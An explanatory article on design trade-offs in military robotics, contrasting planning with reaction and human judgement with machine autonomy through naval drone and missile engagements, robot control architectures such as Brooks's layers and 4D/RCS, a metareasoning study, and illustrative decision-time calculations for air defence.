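# Planning or Reaction, Human Judgement or Machine Autonomy: Design Choices in Military Robotics

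## What are the two trade-offs?

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them for an armed force. Examples include drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, missiles that search for their own targets, and the automatic guns that warships carry as a last defence. Designers must make two choices about every such machine, and commanders make them again whenever they use it. The first is how far the machine should work out the results of its actions before it acts, rather than just react to what it senses. The second is how much a person should decide and how much the machine should. Navies have faced both choices since at least the 1970s, before modern artificial intelligence.

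An engagement on the night of 15 June 2025 involved both trade-offs. The American destroyer USS Thomas Hudner was off the coast of Israel, helping to defend the country against Iranian ballistic missiles, while several unidentified drones circled the ship at 7,500 feet. Most kept their distance, but one dropped several thousand feet and accelerated towards the ship. The crew first made a series of evasive manoeuvres to find out whether the drone was attacking, according to *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* in Naval News, which relies on one unnamed Navy official. Presumably they reasoned that a drone that kept turning with the ship was aiming at it. They treated it as hostile only after these manoeuvres, and the ship's combat system fired an anti-aircraft missile, which hit it less than a mile away. The hit revealed a second drone close behind, already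 too near for the ship's missiles. The combat system selected the five-inch deck gun, whose third shot hit the drone a few hundred feet from the ship.

The crew took time to make a prediction about the first drone and used what they learned. They had no time for such a test with the second, and the range determined the choice of weapon. Some decisions also seem to have moved from the crew to the machine, though Naval News does not report whether a sailor approved the gun's shots. The shift from planning to reaction and the shift from human judgement to machine autonomy happened together here, but they are separate, and much of the argument about military robots goes wrong by treating them as a single shift from slow humans to fast machines.

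Planning, or deliberation, means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their results before acting, which takes time. Reaction means going directly from a sensed situation to an action, with little or no prediction. The second trade-off concerns who or what makes the decision, rather than how it is made. Human judgement is a person's informed decision about whether, where and against whom to use force, which can be made before or during an engagement. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a function, such as steering or selecting a target, without further human input.

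### Four combinations

If the two choices are independent, all four combinations of them should exist, and they do.

| | A person decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | A strike that a staff prepares | A plan that software drafts |
| **Reaction** | A pilot's evasive turn | A gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles |

The staff strike is the slowest of them. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Schraagen describes targeting as a methodical process that may take hundreds of people months. They work out what effect a commander wants, which targets would produce it and what else a strike would do. The crew who release the weapon are only the "sharp end" of this process. In American drone operations over Afghanistan, people other than the crew had usually designated the target.

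A fighter pilot who sees a missile coming and breaks hard to one side is also making a human decision, but it is a trained reaction, made without deliberation. People who argue for human control often have in mind a staff officer who has time to deliberate, while the person at the controls may have to react as the pilot does.

Planning software starts with a task, a map and a list of available units. It generates several courses of action (proposed plans for the task), predicts how each would turn out, and ranks them. A commander may still choose from the list, but the machine has already decided a good deal, including which options the commander sees. The most autonomous robot would receive only a goal, then plan its own route, find its own target and choose how to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, judged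 that nobody had yet fielded a single machine that could do all of this, and that Russia's V2U drone came closest.

The gun is the familiar case of machine reaction. On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, as Navy Times reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers that distance in about six seconds. Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun under computer control, and it can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Its computer predicts where the missile will be a moment later, since otherwise the rounds would miss, but it does not compare alternative sequences of action. (The line between reaction and planning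 is a matter of degree, and this much prediction still counts as reaction.)

The two trade-offs are independent, so all four combinations are possible, though not necessarily equally common. People plan slowly, so a shortage of time tends to lead designers to favour both reaction and machine autonomy. But a computer can sometimes search through many possible plans in the time a person needs to notice a warning light, and in those cases handing the decision to the machine may allow more planning.

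### The cycle from sensing to acting

All four examples follow the same cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Task & Purpose describes this cycle on an American destroyer under missile attack. Sailors in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat, confirm that a radar contact is a missile and not an anomaly. The sailors who run the weapons then engage it with whichever weapon suits the range.

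The best-known account of the cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, who called it the observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop. Boyd's own diagram, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, is more complicated than the popular version, which is a circle of four equal steps in which the faster side wins. In Boyd's diagram, orientation, or making sense of what has been observed, draws on previous experience, cultural traditions, genetic heritage and new information. Boyd also called decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test", which is close to planning in the sense used here, where one forms an expectation, acts on it and sees whether it holds.

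Boyd also drew a second route, which skips the decision step. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* points out that an arrow he labelled "implicit guidance and control" runs from orientation straight to action. The pilot's evasive turn takes this route. It is quick because earlier experience has already shaped the pilot's orientation, and it is only as good as that experience. The same is true of an automatic gun, with engineers' settings in place of training. In Boyd's scheme, speed can therefore come from thinking done beforehand rather than from hurrying each step.

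Boyd's loop describes how a fighter or an organisation behaves, but it doesn't much help a designer divide work between a person and a machine. For that, engineers often use *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It splits a task into four stages that roughly match Boyd's cycle: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper grades automation of the choice of action on a ten-step scale. At step one the computer offers no help. At step five it carries out the action it proposes if the person approves, at step six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at step ten it decides everything and ignores the person.

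A robot can therefore be more autonomous in one task than in another. A drone must sense, interpret, choose and act both to navigate and to attack, and a designer can set the level of autonomy separately for each. One machine may fly a route, avoid the ground and recognise vehicles without help, yet be unable to fire until a person gives permission. Current practice in Ukraine is mixed in this way. CSIS reports that a single attack by a small piloted drone typically occupies three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software has begun to take over some of this work, and navigation assistance and automatic target recognition are already routine, but automating these tasks does not automate the commander's decision.

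### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels commonly describe a person's role in the decision to use force. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the machine can carry it out. With a human on the loop, the machine engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an engagement once someone has launched or activated the machine. The first two correspond roughly to steps five and six of the ten-step scale.

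An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is essentially the definition in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. No definition is universally accepted, but this one is the most cited, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). The American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

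Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, although it dates from the 1970s and, as Schraagen observes, uses no AI. It counts whether or not a sailor stands ready to switch it off, because the directive expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The term therefore covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a very similar definition in its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, and includes landmines. A mine goes off when its sensor registers something that fits a general description, which the ICRC calls a target profile. ICRC lawyers stress that the user of any such weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and may not even know them.

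That last point separates an autonomous weapon from a guided one. If an operator picks out a particular truck on a screen and the drone then steers itself through the final part of the attack, the drone is using terminal guidance. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous for locking on to a target that someone has already chosen. A loitering munition such as the Harpy flies a search pattern over an area and dives on whatever matches its class of target, such as an enemy radar. The two aircraft could look much alike, but the person who launches the Harpy has chosen only an area and a description of the target, not a particular object.

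People disagree about whether software that never leaves a command post can be an autonomous weapon. The ICRC excludes decision-support tools. CSIS wants the definition to include any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without further human intervention, arguing that the lethal choice is increasingly made in such software rather than in the munition. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the dispute some urgency by ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter wording over a new scheme and complains that people routinely use the existing categories interchangeably. Under CSIS's wording, targeting software is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person really decides on each strike, so its classification depends largely on what counts as a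 real decision.

The loop labels are weakest here because they cover only whether a person has to approve, not what that person knows. For *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed serving and retired American officers about identifying aircraft while under attack. One said that a missile is easy to recognise but "all these drones just act like airplanes", and airplanes can be friendly. A former destroyer captain said that when a drone appears at the same bearing and range as a friendly jet but at a lower altitude, the sailors or the radar system may swap the two. The remedy is to select the contact, check it and interrogate it again. The captain said this is hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with fifteen aircraft plus missiles and drones. Ships also share their identifications over a data link, and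 one participant can force a label onto a contact even if another disagrees. An officer who approves a shot at a contact marked hostile is in the loop by any definition, but if the mark is wrong and only seconds remain, the approval may add almost nothing.

People can also exercise judgement before a weapon fires. The operators of a Phalanx don't approve each burst, but they set limits on the speed and angle of approach that will trigger it. If they check that no friendly aircraft are near and set those limits narrowly before switching the gun on, they have exercised judgement about whom it will shoot at. The gun will still destroy a friendly object that fits the limits, but the operators may have judged better than the officer with the mislabelled contact. Official language has moved in this direction. The Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use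 of force", and having a person present at the moment of firing is only one way to provide it.

### What each choice buys, and its price

Planning provides foresight. The Hudner's crew learned something by turning the ship that they could not have learned by watching the radar, and a staff can notice that destroying a bridge today will block its own side's advance next week. But planning takes time and depends on predictions, which fail when the enemy does something else. Reaction is fast and needs no forecast, but a machine or person that only reacts cannot foresee that the obvious response will make things worse, and an enemy who learns what triggers the response can set it off on purpose. The ICRC lists spoofing and other deception among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

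A human decision-maker can use context to interpret a blip, such as knowing that a friendly jet is due back at this hour, that a fishing fleet works these waters, or that the commander wants no escalation tonight. But human decisions take time and attention, and they require a working radio link if the machine is far away. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link, leaving most present-day drones useless. Human control also requires more staff, as the three to six people per drone in Ukraine suggest.

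Letting a machine decide is faster, and the machine can keep going for longer than a person. Officers told Ziezulewicz that crews in the Red Sea were under high stress the whole time they were there. A gun's computer does not tire, although the former destroyer captain said that ships' systems fail regularly. The larger drawback is that the machine acts only on what its sensors measure, such as heat, shape and speed. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human work instead of merely replacing it, and that designers should therefore judge a system first by how it affects the people around it, including their workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skills.

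How much each of these drawbacks matters depends largely on decision time, the interval between detecting something and the last moment at which acting on it still helps. American destroyers meet threats that allow very different decision times in a single passage. CENTCOM (2026) reported that Iranian forces attacked three of them in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 May 2026 with missiles, drones and small boats. A crew may have minutes to watch a boat and warn it off, but it has only seconds to respond to a missile that has slipped past the outer defences.

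## How does a robot combine planning with reaction?

A self-driving off-road vehicle faces about the same range of decision times as a destroyer's crew. It has to correct its steering within a few hundredths of a second, get around a fallen tree within a few seconds, and choose a route that may take two hours to drive. No single method of choosing actions suits all three tasks, so engineers now usually run several at once, each at its own speed. Much of the difficulty is deciding which method controls the wheels when their outputs conflict.

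### Sense, plan, act

The earliest answer was to plan nearly everything. From 1966 to 1972 SRI, a research institute in California, developed a wheeled robot called Shakey with funding from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. It had a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. Given a task, such as rearranging some blocks, a program called STRIPS produced a sequence of ready-made actions to complete it, as Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe. A second program, PLANEX, then started each action in turn and monitored the results.

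The engineers had to simplify the world considerably to make this work. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes Shakey moving on nearly flat floors among specially made blocks, each painted a uniform red, grey or white, under lighting that nearly eliminated shadows. Its computer was too big to carry, so the robot received its commands by radio. Shakey's ready-made actions could correct some errors, which made it less rigid than its later reputation suggests, but it still planned first, and the rest of the system supported the plan.

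In the general scheme engineers call sense-plan-act, sensors feed a model of the world, a planner uses the model to work out a sequence of actions, and an execution system carries them out. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, explains two ways this fails. The world may change while the robot is planning, so that the finished plan no longer fits. Also, if a step doesn't turn out as predicted, the robot carries out the remaining steps in a situation they weren't meant for. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which a robot makes a wrong turn and somebody has to chase it to press the emergency stop.

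### Reaction in layers

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed building a robot's control system in layers, starting with the simplest behavior. Brooks, then at MIT, first built a complete control system that only avoided touching objects. Once that worked, he left it unchanged and added a second layer that made the robot wander, then began a third that made it head for distant places.

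The bottom layer is a simple reactive system. It treats each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds up these forces, and if the total is large enough, the robot moves in the resulting direction. The robot also halts if something is directly ahead. The wandering layer picks a new heading about every ten seconds, combines it with the same forces, and sends the result down to replace the bottom layer's command. Brooks called this "suppression". It lasts only for a set time, so if an upper layer produces nothing, control returns to the layer below and the robot still avoids obstacles.

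This worked rather well in the laboratory. With only the bottom layer running, two people could herd the robot through doors and between rows of disk drives. With all three layers running, it detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached its original goal. Sometimes, however, a sonar error put the goal behind a wall. The robot then drove towards the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled. Another module, which detected only that the robot was idle, started a search for a new goal. This got the robot moving again, although nothing in the system had represented the wall as the cause of the stop.

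A purely reactive robot also has no memory. Sonar can glance off a smooth wall without returning an echo, and a robot that relies only on its current readings will then drive at a wall it detected a moment earlier. Brooks's approach seems to have reached its limit with Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans from offices. Gat found no record of Herbert completing a full retrieval without a fault. Other researchers who tried the method complained that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force a redesign of the whole controller. They also found that the lower layer should sometimes take priority over the upper one.

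### Three layers

Around 1990, at least three groups, including Gat's, independently arrived at a three-part compromise. A controller links sensors directly to motors and runs simple behaviours such as following a wall. A deliberator does the slow work, such as searching a map for a route. A sequencer between them chooses which behaviour to run and switches to another when circumstances change.

Gat explains that there are three parts because each stores something different. The controller stores almost nothing, so it has little that can go out of date. The sequencer stores a record of what has happened, including which doors the robot has already tried. Only the deliberator stores predictions. Gat also argues that, since designers cannot make every behaviour in the controller succeed, they should make each one detect its own failure so that the parts above the controller can respond.

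Gat's robot Alfred used this scheme in a 1993 contest in which robots had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. The organisers supplied an accurate map but not the starting position. Alfred followed walls, recorded its sequence of turns, and compared the sequence with the map until only one position fitted. It had no sensor for coffeepots, so someone had to tell it when the pot was near. It was the only robot to finish. Its controller slowed the robot at any echo and sped it up only after a run of clear readings, so a few missed echoes did little harm. If an obstacle lay to one side, the controller steered away by itself. If the obstacle was straight ahead, the sequencer chose which way to turn, because the controller had no basis for picking a side.

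Alfred's planner was a simple exhaustive search, and Gat's point was that a crude planner was enough when the middle layer was competent. However, a maze with a correct map is an easy setting for a planner, and Gat based the three-part division on experience with working robots rather than on theory. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change, so a sufficiently fast planner could also do the controller's job. In 1998 Gat thought this was unachievable in realistic settings.

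### An army of planners

The US Army's reference architecture, 4D/RCS, instead put a planner at every level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote it for Demo III, an Army programme that built experimental uncrewed ground vehicles. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) models the architecture on a military chain of command. Each level breaks the task it receives from the level above into roughly five to ten steps and passes each step down as a task for the level below. The figures that follow are suggested specifications, not measurements.

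| Level and its job | Plans ahead | Makes a new plan every | Reacts within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo: individual motors | 50 ms | 50 ms | 5 ms |
| Primitive: heading and speed | 500 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Subsystem: avoiding obstacles | 5 s | 500 ms | 200 ms |
| Vehicle: one vehicle's tactics | 50 s | 5 s | 500 ms |
| Section: a few vehicles | 10 min | 50 s | 2 s |
| Platoon | 1 h | 5 min | 5 s |
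| Company | 5 h | 30 min | 10 s |
| Battalion | 24 h | 2 h | 20 s |

The table starts with the lowest level. Up to the Section level, each level plans about ten times further ahead than the one below it. From the Primitive level upwards, each level makes a new plan after about a tenth of the time the old one covers, so its plan is never very old. Each level can react faster than it can plan, except the Primitive level, where the two take equally long.

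Two features of the design limit the computation this takes. First, larger maps have coarser squares. The Primitive level uses 4 cm squares out to 5 m, the Subsystem level 40 cm squares out to 50 m, and the Vehicle level 4 m squares out to 500 m. Each map has about 64,000 squares, so no planner has to search more squares than another. Second, the number of levels grows slowly with the length of the mission. If a plan has k steps, the number of levels needed is roughly log_k(P_H/P_L), where P_H is the longest planning horizon and P_L the shortest. Going from 50 milliseconds to 24 hours multiplies the horizon by about 1.7 million, which would take between six and seven tenfold increases. The design uses seven increases, and so eight levels, because the upper ones extend the horizon only five or six times.

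The architecture can also accept a plan prepared in advance, such as a series of GPS coordinates, so a drone can fly a stored route before it selects a target.

### One vehicle, from route to obstacle

Albus and colleagues work through the example of a two-hour drive at 10 metres a second. The platoon planner sets waypoints about ten minutes apart, or 6 km at that speed, by searching a map that gives each patch of ground a penalty. If contact with the enemy is likely, roads and open fields get high penalties and ground near a tree line gets a low one, so the route follows the trees. If contact is unlikely, the penalties reverse and the same search sends the vehicle along the road.

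The section planner divides the stretch to the first waypoint into one-minute legs of 600 m. The vehicle planner divides each leg into 50 m pieces, the subsystem planner divides those into 5 m pieces, and so on down to the motors. Every five seconds, as the vehicle reaches the end of a 50 m piece, the vehicle planner drops that piece and adds a new one at the far end.

Suppose a fallen tree lies across the track 40 m ahead. The vehicle planner's map may not show it, since its squares are 4 m wide. The subsystem map has squares small enough to show the trunk, and the subsystem planner can plan a path round it within about half a second. The Primitive level turns the new path into headings and speeds, steers round small ruts, and uses its accelerometers to keep the vehicle from rolling over.

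The detour creates a conflict, because the vehicle level planned for the vehicle to reach a certain point by a certain time, and the subsystem level now predicts that it will be late or off to one side. At each level, an executor compares the predicted result with the intended one. It treats a negligible difference as success and goes on to the next step. If the difference is moderate, it adjusts the command, perhaps by increasing speed. If the difference exceeds set limits, it triggers a prepared emergency action, such as stopping or taking cover, to give the planner time to find a better plan. If the new plan fails too, the problem passes up a level, where the planner can choose another route. A person can be called in at any level.

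The lower level tries to fix an error first because it is the quickest, while the upper level keeps control of the goal. This is close to the reverse of suppression in Brooks's robot, where an upper layer replaced a lower one's command. Tight limits make the vehicle keep stopping to replan, while loose limits let it make one acceptable detour after another before any higher level replans the route.

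Combining planning with reaction does not determine how much a person decides. In the design by Albus and colleagues, soldiers can do all of the work, or machines can do all of it under human supervision, and the structure stays the same. For example, a human platoon leader could set the waypoints and let the machine steer around the trees.

*4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Albus, April 2002) reports that the Demo III vehicles regularly crossed more than a kilometre of woods, fields, hills and tall grass without help. At night they were faster and more reliable than human drivers on difficult ground. But they sometimes became hopelessly stuck, or someone had to stop them to prevent an accident. Their laser sensor could not penetrate dust or smoke, so they treated a dust cloud as a solid obstacle. The interim remedy was to stop and wait for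 the cloud to clear.

Albus, the architecture's lead designer, concluded that the trials had validated its basic principles. That seems too strong, because the team had largely built only the three lowest levels, which plan at most five seconds, or 50 m, ahead. The levels that would choose tactics and coordinate vehicles did not yet exist on the machines. The trials are good evidence that frequent short-range planning and fast reaction work together on rough ground, but they provide little evidence about the tactical planning that interests a commander. Albus also said that observers widely expected such vehicles to be useful for tasks like delivering supplies and laying smoke by 2010.

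### Behaviour trees

Many robots now do the sequencer's job with a behaviour tree, a structure that robot engineers adopted from computer games. The tips of the tree are simple actions, such as "drive to the next waypoint", and conditions, such as "the path is clear". A branching point can be a sequence, which runs its branches in order until one fails, or a fallback, which tries them in order until one succeeds. The program runs through the tree from the top many times a second, and each branch returns success, failure or "still running".

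A supply vehicle's behaviour tree might have a fallback at the top with three branches: take cover if under fire, go round if something blocks the path, and otherwise follow the route. The program checks the first branch on every pass, so gunfire interrupts the drive at once without a new plan. The order of the branches also settles conflicts between them, and a person can read and test this order beforehand more easily than Brooks's network of suppressing wires. But a behaviour tree does not itself predict anything. Someone has to write it or a planner has to generate it, and it has no good response to a situation that its design does not cover.

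### A slow model with a fast controller

The newest robots again split control between a slow part and a fast part, but both are now neural networks. A large vision-language model, trained on images and text, interprets the scene and the instruction, and a much smaller network turns that interpretation into movements. According to *UniFS* (2026), the large model in such designs typically runs one to five times a second and the small one 20 to 50 times. Running the large model less often saves more time, but if the gap between the two rates is too wide, the small network acts on outdated guidance.

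*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how waiting for the large model slows a robot's commands. In the ordinary arrangement, the robot cannot get a new command until the large model has finished, and by then the robot has moved, so the command fits an old position. As the large model grew from 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters, the command rate in simulation fell from 9.7 to 4.1 a second. At the lower rate, a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second would travel about 2.4 metres between commands.

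Wang and colleagues let the two networks run separately. The small one has its own camera input and combines it with the large model's most recent output, however old that is. During training, the researchers gave the large model slightly older images than the small network, with a random delay between them, so that the small network learned to work with outdated guidance. The command rate then stayed at 20 a second for every size of model. In simulation the success rate rose by only 1 to 6 percentage points, but on a real humanoid robot picking up objects it rose from 16 out of 24 trials to 23 out of 24. The real-robot test was small and the task was simple, with no opponent trying to move the objects, and most of the team worked for the robot's manufacturer.

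Even here the small network depends on the large one to interpret the task. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) criticises that dependence and proposes two models that can each produce complete actions alone, so neither has to wait for the other's internal results.

Armies are buying similar systems. Scout AI (2025), an American company, announced a 16-month contract to put its Fury model on the US Army's Infantry Squad Vehicles, after which the Army may buy up to $150 million worth. Fury drives by camera alone. Scout AI (2026) later reported a demonstration in which the model turned a commander's stated objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones, without scripted control or manual operation. If the company's accounts of its own product are accurate, one system now covers several levels of the 4D/RCS table that Demo III never reached, although drafting a battle plan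 and flying an air-combat manoeuvre remain very different problems.

### Is it worth planning at all?

All the designs so far decide in advance how often to plan. A 4D/RCS vehicle makes a new obstacle-avoidance plan every half second, whether it is in a car park or a minefield. A robot that uses metareasoning instead decides whether to plan further, based on whether the expected improvement in its action is worth more than the delay. The robot can't know how much a plan would help until it has made the plan, so it needs a quick way to estimate the benefit.

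In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a robot controller to make that guess. It chooses between a reactive policy and a planner that can look a short, medium or long way ahead. The planner nearly always finds good actions but takes time. The reactive policy is a neural network that goes straight from the observed situation to one action. It learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks, so it performs well on those and often badly on the other half.

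Each option is measured by the time it takes. One reactive step takes 1 unit. A plan of k steps takes αk units to compute and another k to carry out, where α is the time needed to look one step further ahead. With α = 0.5, the main setting in the experiments, a plan of 10 steps takes 5 units to compute and 10 to carry out, or 15 in total. If the reactive policy would make the same progress in 10 steps, planning wastes 5 units. Planning saves time only if the policy would need more than 15 units, perhaps because it would wander or get stuck. The robot completes each plan without checking its surroundings again, and nothing can interrupt the plan.

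To guess how well the reactive policy will do, the switch uses disagreement. The policy is really four networks, trained separately on the same examples. In familiar situations they tend to give similar answers, and in unfamiliar ones their answers tend to spread out. Where actions are continuous, such as the movement of an arm, the uncertainty score is the variance of the four answers, summed over the dimensions of the movement. Where the robot chooses from a list of moves, the researchers average the four sets of probabilities p and calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when no move stands out. (This second score also rises when the networks agree that several moves are equally good, so it is not purely a measure of disagreement.)

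The switch's inputs are the uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same information from the last few decisions. They exclude the situation itself, because an unfamiliar scene could mislead the switch as easily as it misleads the reactive policy. The switch was trained by reinforcement learning, in this case trial and error with a score for reaching the goal quickly.

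The researchers compared it with four fixed strategies in five simulated tasks. Scores are total time with a minus sign, so closer to zero is better.

| Task | Learned switch | Always react | Best fixed strategy | Switch's choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push: push boxes to their places | -24.3 | -133.0 | -44.7 (medium plans) | 44% |
| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door | -25.1 | -135.2 | -27.2 (medium plans) | 24% |
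| Fetch: steer a robot arm round obstacles | -12.2 | -132.4 | -30.0 (long plans) | 77% |
| Maze | -19.3 | -56.2 | -24.5 (long plans) | 51% |
| Navigation: move freely round obstacles | -39.6 | -140.8 | -41.2 (short plans) | 20% |

The switch always beat the best fixed strategy, but its margin varied widely. In Fetch it took well under half as long, while in Navigation always using short plans was only about 4% worse. Always reacting did poorly throughout, as expected when half of the tasks were unfamiliar. Removing the information about recent decisions lowered the switch's average score across the five tasks from -24.1 to -43.5, while removing the uncertainty score lowered it only to -36.8. Presumably the switch needs some history to notice that the robot has stopped getting closer to its goal.

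When Labiosa and Hanna increased the resources planning required, the switch chose it less often. As more of the tasks became familiar, the switch chose reaction more often, and when all of them were familiar it stopped planning entirely. Slight noise raised the share of reactive choices across the five tasks from about 45% to 70% and cut the share of long plans from about 20% to 5%. In the tasks with a fixed list of moves, slight noise meant a one-in-ten chance that the robot made a random move instead of the one selected. Still more noise brought back some short and medium plans, since the reactive policy remained weak on unfamiliar tasks.

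Noise badly disrupts a long plan when the robot must carry it out to the end without sensing its surroundings. A 4D/RCS vehicle makes a new plan after completing about a tenth of the old one, so the same noise would probably do less damage. The experiment therefore supports reacting over following a plan blindly, but provides much less evidence on whether reacting is better than replanning often.

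Irreversible mistakes also seem to make planning more valuable. In Box Push, a box pushed into the wrong corner may be stuck there permanently. The switch used only reactive steps and long plans in this task, and always making short plans scored -306.1, far worse than always reacting. The researchers infer that the switch learned to avoid reacting where an error could not be undone. That is plausible, but Box Push, the only task with irreversible errors, also requires long sequences of moves, and no experiment varied irreversibility alone.

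In a final experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's solutions. As the policy's uncertainty fell, the switch gradually stopped using the planner, so the robot later reacted where it had planned during training. Boyd made a similar point about fighter pilots, whose quick reactions draw on earlier experience.

### An enemy in the environment

Labiosa and Hanna assume that the planner has a perfect model of the world, that no other agent is present, and that nothing moves while the robot plans. They list these assumptions as limitations to relax in future work. In war, an opponent actively tries to violate all three.

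A decoy or a new kind of camouflage undermines the assumption of a perfect model. It makes the planner's predictions wrong, and a longer plan then only prolongs the mistake. An enemy might need very little to cause such an error. The Demo III vehicles stopped for dust clouds, so anyone who knew this could have halted one with a smoke grenade. The uncertainty score offers only partial protection, because four networks that learned from the same examples are likely to share blind spots. A good decoy could make all four give the same wrong answer.

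An opponent can also exploit the switch between planning and reacting. If a robot stops to plan when it sees something strange and reacts when it sees something familiar, an enemy can show it something strange whenever a pause would help, or imitate something familiar to make it react. The simulated tasks include no opponent who would try either tactic.

In the study, each unit of delay carries the same penalty, and delay does not make the finished plan any worse. On a battlefield, a robot may wait an hour without harm and then lose everything in two seconds. Suppose an attack will arrive in 4 units, with α still at 0.5. A 10-step plan takes 5 units to compute, so it would be finished too late. A 6-step plan takes 3 units, which leaves one in which to act, provided the attacker has not changed course in the meantime. The humanoid experiment suggests that acting on old information causes problems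 even when no one is hostile.

The numbers therefore don't apply to combat, but the same factors probably favor planning or reaction there. Planning is more useful when a situation is unfamiliar, when predictions are reliable and when mistakes are permanent. Reaction is more useful when time is short, when the situation resembles past practice or when events will soon spoil a plan. Combat often combines conditions that favor planning with conditions that favor reaction. For example, an attack may be both unfamiliar and fast, and a shot fired in response can't be undone.

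When a robot will have no time to plan, engineers usually do the planning in advance. In 4D/RCS, a level that has no time to search for tactics picks one from a library that people prepared earlier, and the emergency actions are prepared the same way. These actions are fairly safe for a ground vehicle, because it can stop or take cover and then change course a minute later if the alarm was false. A ship's automatic gun has no safe default, because the ship may be lost if the gun holds fire, and no later plan can correct the error if it fires at the wrong aircraft.

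## When is there too little time for a person to decide?

With enough time, a crew could check every target before an automatic weapon fires. The time available is roughly R/v, where R is the range at which radar first detects an object and v is the speed at which it approaches. A missile detected 20 km away and approaching at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, arrives in about 67 seconds.

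The crew can't use all of that time for thinking, because the defence takes time too. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to establish a steady track. Its interceptor missiles average 900 metres a second and cannot hit anything closer than 2 km. The crew also wants time for a second shot, and needs 5 seconds to recognise a miss and launch again. These are round numbers for illustration. The calculation works backwards from the ship:

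- The second interceptor takes 2.2 seconds to fly 2 km, so it must leave when the missile is 2.7 km away.
- Five seconds before that, the missile is 4.2 km away. The first interceptor must meet it there at the latest.
- The first interceptor takes 4.6 seconds to fly 4.2 km, so it must leave when the missile is 5.6 km away.

The crew must decide while the missile flies from 20 km to 5.6 km, which takes 48 seconds. Tracking takes 10 of those seconds, leaving a person about 38 seconds to judge the contact. Giving up the second shot would add about 10 seconds. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second, roughly three times the speed of sound, would arrive in 20 seconds. The crew would then have no time for a second shot, and a person would have about 6 seconds to decide on the first.

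Detection range matters as much as speed. A missile skimming the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is roughly 20 km away. Temperature, humidity, wind and waves also affect how far radar energy travels, according to CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs. Detecting the slower missile 5 km later would take away 17 of the crew's 38 seconds. Ukraine also uses acoustic sensors to detect drones, but the Institute for the Study of War has warned that some of them may miss a jet drone that goes quiet near its target, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*.

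### Slow drones, salvos and bridges

A slow drone gives people much longer to decide. Russia's original Shahed attack drones have propellers and fly at about 185 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. But Ukraine often sends cheap interceptor drones against them, which are also slow. The table assumes that the defenders detect an attacker at 20 km and must hit it at least 5 km short of a city. Their interceptor flies at 370 km/h, which Reuters gives as the top speed of a new model made by SkyFall.

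| Attacker's speed | Time to cover 20 km | Time left to track it and decide |
|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h | 6 min 29 s | 4 min 3 s |
| 500 km/h | 2 min 24 s | 59 s |
| 700 km/h | 1 min 43 s | 28 s |
| 1,000 km/h | 1 min 12 s | 5 s |

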